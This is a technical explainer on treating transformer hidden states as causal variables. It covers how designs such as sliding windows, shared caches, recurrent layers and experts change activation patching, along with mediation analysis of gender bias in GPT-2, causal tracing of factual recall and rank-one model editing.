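In a standard layer, the MLP reads the state after attention has updated it. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, computes the two side by side, as Geva and colleagues note:

```
standard:   m_i^(l) = MLP^(l)( h_i^(l-1) + a_i^(l) )
parallel:   m_i^(l) = MLP^(l)( h_i^(l-1) )
```

GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, which removes the arrow from the attention output to the MLP within each layer. The arrows between hidden states stay the same, because h_i^(l) still depends on the same i states from the previous layer. But when attention brings information to a position in layer l, no MLP can process it there until layer l+1. If we count attention and the MLP as separate steps, the longest route through GPT-J's 28 layers has 28 steps instead of 56.

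Patching a whole hidden state works as before. But if a researcher replaces only a_i^(l), or blocks attention in layer l, the output of that layer's MLP doesn't change.

### Sliding windows

A sliding-window layer lets each position attend only to the latest w positions, including itself. One such layer carries information up to w−1 positions forward, so l consecutive layers carry it up to l(w−1) positions.

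Google's Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), 50 of them have a window of 1,024 tokens and the other ten are global, meaning they attend to the whole text. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same ratio of five windowed layers to one global layer. Each windowed layer can carry information up to 1,023 positions, so the 50 windowed layers alone could carry it 51,150 positions. Information from a token 10,000 positions back needs ten windowed layers or one global layer to reach the current position.

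A prompt that fits inside the window, such as the Space Needle prompt, gives the standard graph. On longer texts, blocking attention to a token 5,000 positions back has no effect in a windowed layer. Blocking one layer at a time would therefore show a direct effect in at most ten of the 60 layers. That pattern would partly reflect the design rather than where the model learned to look things up. Patching a state likewise has exactly zero effect on the prediction if the remaining layers can't carry the change to the last position.

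Models may make little use of the longest relays. In DeepSeek's V4 models, every layer has a 128-token window, usually alongside some form of long-range attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that if the windowed keys and values for a saved text weren't stored, restoring them exactly requires rerunning the last 128 tokens per layer, or 5,504 tokens for the 43 layers of V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on that model's successor, describes rerunning only the last 128 tokens in total, with a negligible loss of response quality. Individual states could still change in ways that a quality score wouldn't show.

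With this shortcut, the states of any new text depend on where the saved text ended, so two runs on the same words can give different states. Researchers who compare runs should process both texts from the beginning.

### Keys and values from another layer

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but only four of them compute keys and values for long-range attention. The other layers reuse them but compute their own queries, as well as their own keys and values for the 128-token window.

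| Layers | Source of the long-range keys and values |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | none (window only) |
| 3–8 | states of layer 2 |
| 9–14 | states of layer 8 |
| 15–20 | states of layer 14 |
| 21–40 | states of layer 20 |

A state in layer 20 therefore has arrows into all 20 layers above it. The states of layer 30 no longer form a separating set, because layers 31 to 40 can receive input directly from layer 20.

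Suppose a researcher patches a state in layer 30 at a position far from the end. Distant positions still read the keys and values from layer 20, so the patch can spread only through the windows. To change what distant positions read, the researcher has to patch layer 20 or edit the shared cache, where a single edit affects 20 layers.

The program runs only the last 128 prompt tokens through the upper half of the network. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the first 9,872 positions therefore have no states above layer 20, so there is no layer-30 state to patch at those positions.

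Many models also share keys and values among several attention heads in a layer, so changing a key affects all of these heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by patching each head's output instead. In DeepSeek-V4's long-range attention, the same vector serves as both key and value. Testing the key and value channels separately, as Haklay and colleagues do, would require giving the attention calculation two different copies of this vector, one as the key and one as the value.

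### More than one residual stream

A standard residual stream adds up all earlier outputs with equal weight. As the sum grows, each layer's share of it shrinks, which the developers of the Kimi models call dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Their remedy, Attention Residuals, replaces the sum with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula:

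```
input to layer l at one position = Σ_(n=0..l-1) α_(l,n) v_n
```

Here v_0 is the embedding, v_n is the output of layer n, and the weights α come from a softmax over depth. Every earlier output at a position has its own arrow into every later layer. If a researcher replaces only the input to layer 20, layer 21 still computes its input as a new mix of the stored outputs, so a full patch has to replace all the stored outputs at that position.

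The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a less resource-intensive version that adds up the outputs within each block of four transformer layers. Later layers select from the completed sums and the current partial one, so there are fewer vectors to replace.

DeepSeek-V4 keeps four residual streams per position, and a patch needs to cover all of them. In V4.1-Flash, it must also cover a few mixing weights that each block passes to the next. V4.1-Flash also adds Engram, which looks up a stored vector for the latest two, three and four tokens and feeds it into the 2nd and 15th layers. This adds arrows from the tokens directly to those layers, so the original tokens still influence layer 15 even if a researcher replaces every state in layer 14.

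### Attention that selects positions by content

Sliding windows remove the same arrows from every text of a given length. In other models, the arrows depend on what the text contains. About half of DeepSeek-V4's layers work as follows:

1. The layer merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry.
2. A small scoring network, the indexer, compares the current position with every earlier entry.
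3. Attention reads only the entries with the highest scores (512 in V4-Flash and 1,024 in V4-Pro), plus the latest 128 tokens.

Most of the other layers merge 128 tokens into each entry and read all the entries. In a text of a million tokens, a selecting layer in V4-Flash has about 250,000 entries and reads 0.2% of them. It reads all its entries if the text has no more than 2,048 tokens.

An entry that the indexer rejects can still affect the output. A tiny change to its content has no effect through this layer, but a larger change can raise its score enough that the indexer selects it and drops another entry. A token's influence, measured by derivatives, can therefore be zero even when replacing the token would change the answer.

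Patching has a similar complication. A new state can change which entries later layers select, so the result combines the effects of new content and new arrows. One way to separate them is to run the patch twice, once with the indexer selecting again and once with the selection from the unpatched run. In V4.1-Flash, the first selection in the upper half has wide effects because it limits later selections to a pool of at most 16,384 positions.

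Blocking a single token is also difficult. Neighbouring entries overlap, so each draws on eight tokens, and one token contributes to two entries. Removing a whole entry also removes information from the other tokens it draws on. To block only one token, the researcher has to take it out of the merging step as well as the window. Blocking an entry before selection, rather than after, also leaves room for another to be selected. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) had to handle the two kinds of layer in V4-Flash separately, restricting the indexer in 21 layers and the more heavily merged entries in 20.

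*Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that merged entries are valid only for the text that produced them. Adding one word near the beginning changes which later tokens share an entry, so the two prompts in a patching experiment should have the same number of tokens, with matching words at the same positions.

### Recurrent and linear-attention layers

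A recurrent layer has no growing cache. It keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each position and passes to the next. In many current designs, the memory is a matrix M that returns a value when multiplied by a key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update for Kimi Delta Attention, which in simplified notation is

```
p_i = M_(i-1) D_i k_i                           value now stored under the key
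M_i = M_(i-1) D_i + β_i · (v_i - p_i) ⊗ k_i     move it towards the new value
```

D_i fades parts of the old memory at different rates, β_i sets the strength of the correction, and ⊗ combines two vectors into a matrix. Suppose the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1, the new value is 5, and nothing fades. After the update, the memory returns 5 for that key if β_i = 1 and 4 if β_i = 0.5.

This adds arrows within a layer, from M_(i-1) to M_i. A position's ancestors don't change, but everything that earlier positions contribute to position i in that layer has to pass through M_(i-1), whose size doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

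Most models that use such layers are hybrids. Kimi (2026) names Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals as the basis of Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) counts 69 recurrent layers and 24 full-attention layers in the model. In the later K3.1 Pro, those 24 layers select which positions to attend to based on content. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, while Falcon-H1 runs recurrence and attention in parallel within each layer.

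A recurrent layer has no attention weight to set to zero. In K3, if a researcher blocked attention from the last position to "Space", the 69 recurrent layers, out of 93, could still carry information from "Space" to the last position. Skipping the memory update at "Space" would remove the word for all later positions, not just the last. To affect only the last position, the researcher has to give it a separate memory, computed without "Space".

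Researchers can also replace the whole recurrent memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They used two contexts with different small dictionaries and instructions to answer in different languages. They combined the key-value cache from the first context with the recurrent memory from the second, then asked for a dictionary entry. In at least 99% of cases, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B gave the entry from the first context in the language requested in the second.

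In a second experiment, they kept one channel and reset the other:

| Kept from the context | Retrieving an item (share of normal accuracy) | Answering in the requested language (share of normal accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key-value cache | 64–98% | about 1% |
| Recurrent memory | 0% | 70–80% |

With only the cache, the models replied in English but could still name the requested language, so the 1% wasn't due to the instruction missing from the cache. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures may occur because a reset produces a combination the model never normally encounters. The swap is more convincing because both halves come from ordinary contexts. But neither experiment completely separates the two kinds of layer, since the attention layers compute their keys and values from states that recurrent layers have already updated.

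### Looped layers

A looped model applies the same group of layers several times before it predicts a word. A model that runs four layers eight times has the same arrows as an ordinary 32-layer model, and so the same longest route of 32 updates, but its functions repeat every four updates. The loop returns the group's output to the bottom of the group at the same position, whereas latent reasoning passes the model's final state to the next position.

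"Layer 3" now refers to eight different states at each position. *Beyond the Training Horizon* therefore specifies each patch by pass, position and location within the group, and sometimes repeats the patch on later passes. It also inserts a state from one pass into another at the same position, which shows whether the model treats the two states alike. A patching or blocking operation attached to layer 3 in the code may run on every pass unless the researcher restricts it.

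### Experts and links between texts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. V4-Flash has 256 and chooses six, plus one that every token uses. If the router uses only the position's own state, the layer adds no arrows to the graph, although patching that state may change which experts are chosen. In the first three layers of V4-Flash, a fixed rule chooses the experts based on the input token, so these layers also depend directly on the token. If a researcher replaces the state at layer 2 with one from a different token, layer 3 still uses the original token's experts unless the researcher changes those too.

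Some systems also limit how many tokens from a batch, the group of texts that the hardware processes together, can go to each expert. If an expert has room for four tokens and the router sends it five, one has to skip that expert or go to another. Which one may depend on the other texts in the batch, and this links their otherwise separate graphs. If the system gives priority to the highest router scores, a later token can displace an earlier one in the same text, which breaks the rule that information flows only forwards.

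A model can balance the load without such links. V4.1-Flash adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts the correction after every training step. Once training ends, the correction is constant, so it doesn't depend on the batch.

Even without a capacity limit, rounding errors can depend on the batch. DeepSeek wrote its V4 software so that a token's output is identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch. On other systems, researchers can process one prompt at a time or keep the rest of the batch the same. They can measure any remaining variation by running the same prompt twice without a patch.

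### Adjustments for each design

| Design | Change to the graph | Replacing a state | Blocking attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel attention and MLP | No arrow from attention to the MLP within a layer | Whole states as usual | The MLP responds one layer later |
| Sliding window | No arrows from positions w or more back | Check that the remaining layers can reach the last position | Use layers where the arrow exists |
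| Shared keys and values | Arrows skip layers | Patch the layer that supplies them | Block both the shared entries and the window |
| Attention Residuals | Each layer reads all earlier outputs at its position | Replace every stored output | As usual |
| Selection by content | Arrows depend on the text | Compare a fixed and a fresh selection | Cover merging, selection and the window |
| Recurrent layers | The past arrives through one memory | Replace the memory too | Supply a memory computed without the token |
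| Looped layers | The same functions repeat | Specify the pass | Specify the passes |
| Experts with capacity limits | Links between texts in a batch | Keep the batch the same | Keep the batch the same |

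## Why can a hidden state be treated as a cause and replaced?

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 on the Space Needle prompt, replaces the layer-5 state of "le" with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes from "Seattle" to "Paris", replacing the state caused the change, because the researcher changed nothing else. Such direct evidence is rare in medicine or economics, but it is available here because a transformer already has the form of a structural causal model, a standard mathematical description of how causes produce effects.

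### A transformer as a structural causal model

A structural causal model has outside (exogenous) variables, inside (endogenous) variables and one equation for each inside variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's parents in a causal graph and sometimes from outside variables. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that we run the model by choosing values for the outside variables, then computing the inside variables in the order of the arrows, starting with the nodes that have no parents.

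Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small neural network in this form, with the input as its only outside variable. A transformer fits it just as well:

```
outside variables:   x_1, ..., x_T                  the tokens
inside variables:    every h_i^(l), and the prediction P

equations:           h_i^(0) = emb(x_i) + pos(i)
                     h_i^(l) = f^(l)( h_1^(l-1), ..., h_i^(l-1) )
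                     P       = decode( h_T^(L) )
```

Here f^(l) stands for everything layer l does (attention, the MLP and the additions). In most applications, the equations also contain noise terms for influences the causal model omits, such as a patient's genes, but a transformer's equations need no noise terms because they are complete. If the transformer then generates text, the random draws that pick the tokens are also outside variables, and two runs are comparable only if they use the same draws.

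An intervention replaces the equation of an inside variable with a chosen value, in the definition given by *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026):

```
before:   h_4^(5) = f^(5)( h_1^(4), ..., h_4^(4) )
after:    h_4^(5) = v
```

When we replace a hidden state with a value v, the state no longer depends on its parents. The model computes the state's descendants from v, using the same functions as before, and all other states keep their values.

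Setting a state is different from observing it. In the earlier example with 16 states, h_1^(2) and h_3^(2) can vary together because they share an ancestor, but overwriting h_1^(2) does not change h_3^(2). Someone who only recorded the two states might wrongly conclude that one drives the other.

Causal analysis usually has to assume that changing one mechanism doesn't disturb the others, a principle that *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to language models. The assumption can easily fail for people, since a patient prescribed aspirin may also start eating more carefully. In a transformer, it holds automatically when a researcher overwrites a state, because the program still computes everything else by the same rules. Changing a weight is much less local because the model uses each layer's matrices at every position. For the seven-token prompt, a new weight in layer 5 alters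 seven equations.

We know every equation in GPT-2 small, but we still need experiments to find out what those equations imply. They contain about 124 million learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which states matter for "Seattle".

### Why medicine has a harder problem

A doctor can't see the same patient both treated and untreated, a difficulty the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical trials work around it by treating a random half of the patients and comparing the two groups, which gives the average effect of the treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that language models avoid this difficulty.

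A trial of this kind is still not enough when the question is about an intermediate cause. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. To find out how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin, we would have to withhold the drug from each patient but give them the amount of aspirin they would have taken if given the drug. We can't know that amount without giving them the drug, and then they are no longer untreated.

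Pearl shows that researchers can estimate the average effect of aspirin on recovery under extra assumptions, for example that no unmeasured factor influences both aspirin use and recovery. With a language model, they don't need these assumptions or a control group. They can run the model on one prompt, save a hidden state, and insert it into a run on another prompt. The first run affects the second only through the inserted state.

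The effect for a single pair of prompts is therefore exact, apart from rounding. Uncertainty arises when researchers generalise from the prompts they tested to others. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound in Asiaee's paper implies that 738 randomly chosen pairs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This holds only if researchers choose the number of pairs in advance, rather than checking the average as they go and stopping when it looks good.

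### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x* be the original input and x the altered one. Y is a number read from the output, such as the probability of "Seattle", and Z is the hidden state under study, called the mediator. Z(x) is the value of that state on input x, and Y(x, z) is the value of Y on input x with the state set to z.

```
total effect                Y(x) - Y(x*)
natural direct effect       Y(x, Z(x*)) - Y(x*)
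natural indirect effect     Y(x*, Z(x)) - Y(x*)
controlled direct effect    Y(x, z) - Y(x*, z)       for some fixed z
```

The natural direct effect is the change in the output when we alter the input but hold the state at its value on the original input. The natural indirect effect is the change when we keep the original input but give the state the value it would have had on the altered input. These are Pearl's definitions, though *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called it "pure".

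The controlled direct effect uses the same fixed value of z for both inputs. There's no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant can't block the direct path from the input to the output.

The natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they need not in a nonlinear one such as a transformer. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and aspirin alone does nothing, the drug's total effect is 1. Its natural direct effect is 0 because the drug fails without aspirin, and its natural indirect effect is also 0 because aspirin fails without the drug. The controlled direct effect is 1 when aspirin is fixed at a normal dose.

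### The nurse and the man

Vig and colleagues used these definitions to study gender bias in GPT-2. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after two prompts:

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The nurse said that" | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| "The man said that" | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Because such ratios vary widely between prompts, they divided each change by the original ratio:

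```
total effect = (13.1 - 0.14) / 0.14 = 13.1 / 0.14 - 1 ≈ 92.6
```

A large total effect doesn't by itself measure prejudice. If the model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", the ratio would be 1, but the total effect would still be 12.1, because "man" rightly makes "he" more likely.

The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3 on prompts built from 17 sentence patterns and a long list of occupations. It was 0.12 when the weights were random. Both networks have the same arrows in their causal graphs, so training accounts for nearly all of the effect.

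To find how much of the effect passes through one component, such as a single number in the hidden state of the occupation word, the experiment has three steps:

1. Run "The man said that" and save the component's value at "man".
2. Run "The nurse said that", but set the component at "nurse" to the saved value.
3. Read the new ratio of "he" to "she", divide it by 0.14 and subtract 1.

If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, the component's indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To measure the direct effect, we instead run the "man" prompt with the component held at its "nurse" value and compare the resulting ratio with 0.14.

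An indirect effect of 0.5 is about 0.5% of the total effect of 92.6 when Y is the ratio. If we instead measure Y in the same experiment as the logarithm of that ratio, which is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", the two prompts differ by 4.54 and the component contributes 0.41, or 9%.

The scale also affects how components appear to combine. If ten components each multiplied the ratio by 1.5, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 58, a joint effect of 57. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of all the neurons (their term for the individual numbers in a hidden state) added up to 4.0, while replacing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that neurons reinforce each other, but some of this gap would appear even if each neuron just added a fixed amount to the logit difference.

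Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer the logit difference. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also improves when a patch only makes the wrong answer less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately.

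Vig and colleagues found that replacing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of replacing all of them. They also tested attention weights, with prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he" and measured how this affected whether the model continued the sentence as if the pronoun meant the nurse or the farmer. Replacing the weights in 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of replacing them in all 144. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so heads outside the 10 weren't necessarily inactive.

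### Results that follow from the graph

We can be certain of some effects without running an experiment. In the earlier example of a model with three layers and four tokens, suppose we replace the second token so that the prediction changes. We call the run on the original text the clean run and the run on the altered text the corrupted run. The diagram shows the effect of restoring one state at a time to its clean value in the corrupted run. "Full" means that the clean prediction returns exactly, and a question mark means that the effect can only be found by experiment.

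```
layer 3      0        0        0       full
layer 2      0        ?        ?        ?
layer 1      0        ?        ?        ?
layer 0      0       full      0        0
           pos. 1   pos. 2   pos. 3   pos. 4
```

Position 1 comes before the altered token, so its states are the same in both runs and restoring them changes nothing. The layer-0 states of positions 3 and 4 are also the same, because they depend only on their own tokens. In layer 3, only h_4^(3) affects the prediction, so restoring it completely recovers the clean prediction, and restoring the other three does nothing. Restoring h_2^(0) amounts to undoing the change to the text.

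Six of the 16 states remain open. In general, if only the token at position k differs, the number of open states is

```
(T - k + 1) × (L - 1)
```

When only "Space" is replaced in the Space Needle prompt, 66 of the 91 hidden states in GPT-2 small are open. The effect of an open state can be zero, negative, or larger than the total effect.

Restoring a whole layer recovers the clean prediction exactly, since a layer is a separating set. Only the positions from the altered token onwards need restoring (h_2^(1), h_3^(1) and h_4^(1) in the example), because the earlier ones are already clean. Restoring position 2 in every layer from 1 upwards doesn't guarantee a full recovery, because the layer-1 states at positions 3 and 4 also depend on its corrupted layer-0 state. If several tokens differ between the prompts, restoring just one of their layer-0 states is generally not enough for a full recovery.

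These guaranteed results are good tests of the code. If restoring a state at position 1 changes the output by more than a rounding error, the code has a bug or the model doesn't have the standard graph. For the designs in the previous section, researchers have to derive the guaranteed results again from each design's graph.

Vig and colleagues' neuron results include a check of this kind. When they replaced all the neurons at the occupation word, the indirect effect equalled the total effect in all five GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, for example, both were 112.3. They point out that this is true by definition. Replacing only the word's layer-0 state would have given the same result.

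The graph also helps separate discoveries from results that any transformer would show. Replacing the occupation word's whole state has the full effect in layer 0 and no effect in the last layer, even in an untrained network, so it is unsurprising that Vig and colleagues found the strongest neurons in the lowest layers. The small rise they found in the middle layers of the trained models is more informative, because it doesn't follow from the graph and didn't appear in the random network. Meng and colleagues likewise call it unsurprising that the last token's states have strong effects in the last layers.

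### Restoring and corrupting

A pair of prompts allows two experiments on the same state. Researchers can insert its clean value into the corrupted run or its corrupted value into the clean run:

```
gain from restoring  = Y(corrupted, Z clean) - Y(corrupted)
loss from corrupting = Y(clean) - Y(clean, Z corrupted)
```

Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring a state "denoising" and corrupting it "noising". The state is sufficient for the clean answer if restoring it brings that answer back, and necessary if corrupting it destroys the answer. They stress that neither result implies the other.

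They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer detects the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word destroys the answer, so corruption reveals every part of the circuit, whereas restoration reveals only the neuron. If we restore the head's output, the position still contains a random word instead of "Peace", and the neuron doesn't respond. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already includes everything the head and the two words contributed. Restoring a state can therefore be sufficient to recover the answer even when the important computation happened in its ancestors.

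The outcome is different if a component needs only one of two inputs, for example because two attention heads supply the same name:

| How the inputs combine | Restoring one input | Corrupting one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are needed | no effect | destroys the answer |
| Either is enough | restores the answer | no effect |

Pearl's patient is an example of the first row, because aspirin has no effect without the drug, but a treated patient doesn't recover without aspirin. Meng and colleagues define their indirect effect as the gain in the correct answer's probability when they restore a state. A state that works only together with another state will therefore score zero if the other remains corrupted, even if both are necessary for the correct answer.

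The two experiments also show when direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. With the corrupted prompt as the reference, the gain from restoring is the natural indirect effect. The total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus the loss from corrupting, a special case of a theorem in Pearl's paper. The natural direct and indirect effects therefore sum to the total effect exactly when the gain and the loss are equal.

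Vig and colleagues tested this equality for attention heads by comparing the effect of changing a head's weights under the original pronoun and the altered one. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04, close to the 1 expected if the two effects were equal. It accounted for 78% of the variation, so the agreement was good on average but not exact for every head and prompt.

Software defaults can hide the choice of direction from users. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answer quality, corrupts components by default, with restoring as an option. If no second prompt is available, it can set a component to zero instead. Zeroing is still an intervention, but it removes everything the component carried rather than one chosen difference between two prompts.

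Researchers often express the result of restoring as a fraction of the total effect. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after restoring a state, the recovery is

```
(2 - (-1)) / (3 - (-1)) = 0.75
```

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, because a patch may push the output the wrong way or overshoot the clean result. Asiaee's version sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. The statistical bound requires this, but it can distort an average. If a patch scores 0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its average is 0 before this change and 0.25 after it.

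In either direction, the result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Exchanging states with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Exchanging them with an Italian version locates the parts that handle the language, and comparing a prompt that uses "in the city of" with one that uses "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact the model retrieves. A state that restores "Rome" in the Louvre prompt is sufficient only because the rest of that prompt still requires a location as its completion.

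## What did restoring single states reveal about how facts are recalled?

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Meng and colleagues restored states one at a time to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location, a method they call causal tracing. GPT-2 XL is the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

### Three runs on one prompt

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the program saves every hidden state.
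2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the layer-0 states of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can still read "is in downtown" but has lost much of the information about which landmark the prompt names.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but sets one state to its clean value.

The state's indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings and repeated each trace with ten draws. Weaker noise, with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, barely changed the answers, leaving almost nothing to restore.

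They traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL knew. They chose these by having the model continue prompts from CounterFact, their dataset of facts, and keeping those where it gave the right answer before any other capitalised word. The correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report the average drop, called the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

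### The early site and the late site

Restoring a single state had strong effects at the last token of the subject ("le") in the middle layers and at the last token of the prompt ("downtown") in the upper layers. Meng and colleagues call these the early site and the late site.

| What they restored | Position | Layers | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state | end of subject | one (layer 15) | 8.7 |
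| MLP outputs | end of subject | ten (centred on layer 17) | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | end of subject | ten | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | end of prompt | ten (centred on layer 32) | 8.0 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the first comes from restoring one vector and the others from restoring ten. Restoring a hidden state also brings back all the clean corrections up to that layer. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP, which brings back only one correction, had almost no effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers.

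The 8.7-point gain is uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives the probability after restoring the layer-15 state as 15.0%, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the ten MLP outputs, so one of the two may be a copying error. Either way, restoring one vector of 1,600 numbers recovers between a third and a half of the total effect.

The late site follows from the causal graph and would also appear in an untrained network, because the last token's final state alone determines the prediction.

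The graph provides no such guarantee for the early site. When the noise covers several tokens, restoring "le" at layer 0 recovers only the last fragment of the name. Restoring it at layer 15 recovers whatever information the model has computed about the whole name by that layer, which later positions can evidently use.

In the causal graph, the clean states at the early site, "le", can't depend on the later words "is in downtown". If the model retrieves the city there, it does so without any indication that the city will be needed. Meng and colleagues therefore suggest that the model recalls several properties of the subject at "le", and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the last token.

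### Exceptions behind the average

Some facts don't fit this pattern. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". In both cases the first word is enough to answer the question. "Madame" mattered most for where Madame de Montesson died, which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her. In another prompt, the model's prediction that a musician played the piano seemed to depend mainly on the word "performing".

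The best layer also varied between prompts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective state at the end of the subject for each prompt, the average probability rose by about 11 points to 19.5%.

The early site still appeared when the noise also covered the token after the subject, and when the noise matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings. It also appeared in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers played a larger part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

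Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with swapping it for another, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", using 145 pairs of prompts. They restored the MLP outputs at the end of the subject in GPT-2 XL, usually five layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring these outputs peaked clearly around layer 16. With swaps, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out from the neighbouring layers.

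Part of the gap may arise because the two experiments measure different things. A swap leaves the model with a landmark in a European capital, so restoring a state only has to supply the difference between two landmarks. After noise, it also has to supply the information that the subject is a landmark. Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise pushes the model's states outside their normal range. They don't claim that the noise results are wrong, and in some arithmetic tasks the swaps gave the sharper peak.

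They also found that restoring several adjacent layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring them one by one and adding up the effects. Meng and colleagues restored spans of ten layers, so their results may make recall look more concentrated than it is.

### Freezing the MLPs

A strong effect at "le" doesn't show that the model retrieves "Seattle" there. The restored state might carry only the name, leaving later positions to look up the city. Meng and colleagues tested this by changing the graph. They restored the state at layer l but held all later MLP outputs at the same position at the values from the corrupted run:

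```
usual graph, k > l:    h_i^(k) = h_i^(k-1) + a_i^(k) + m_i^(k)

frozen MLPs, k > l:    h_i^(k) = h_i^(k-1) + a_i^(k) + m_i^(k) from the corrupted run
```

The restored information can still travel up the residual stream, and later positions can still attend to it. But the MLPs above layer l at that position can no longer respond to it.

With the MLPs frozen, restoring a state in the lowest layers had almost no effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as it did without freezing. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between layers. The MLPs in the middle layers therefore have to process the clean name from a low layer before it can help the model recall the fact, and the later MLPs matter little after that.

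The method itself produces some of this transition. Restoring a state at layer 40 leaves only a few MLPs above it to freeze, so the gap between the two graphs has to close towards the top. But the graph doesn't require the gap to close in the middle layers, or to appear only for the MLPs.

The experiment shows that the MLPs at the end of the subject are necessary, but not what they do. They might add "Seattle" to the state, or they might combine three word fragments into a representation of the Space Needle from which later layers retrieve the city. The loss of effect would look much the same in either case.

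### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs store facts about subjects, and that any one of those layers could hold any given fact. If so, it should be possible to replace a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP. They developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this.

ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP, W, as a lookup table that receives a key vector k and returns a value Wk. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.) Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

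1. Run the model on the subject after 50 short random texts and average the vectors that reach W at the subject's last token. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for an MLP output at that token that makes "Paris" likely, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". This gives the value v*.
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*, with as little effect on other keys as possible.

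The last step has an exact solution:

```
W_new = W + (v* - W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ( (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k* )
```

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and is estimated from Wikipedia. The added term is a column times a row, so it is a matrix of rank one. Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix and W returns a single number. If W returns 2 for the key (1, 0) and should return 5, the edit adds 3 for that key. For another subject's key, say (0.1, 0.9), it adds only 0.3.

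Meng and colleagues tested such edits on 7,500 false facts and compared ROME with fine-tuning, which trains one layer's weights on the new statement.

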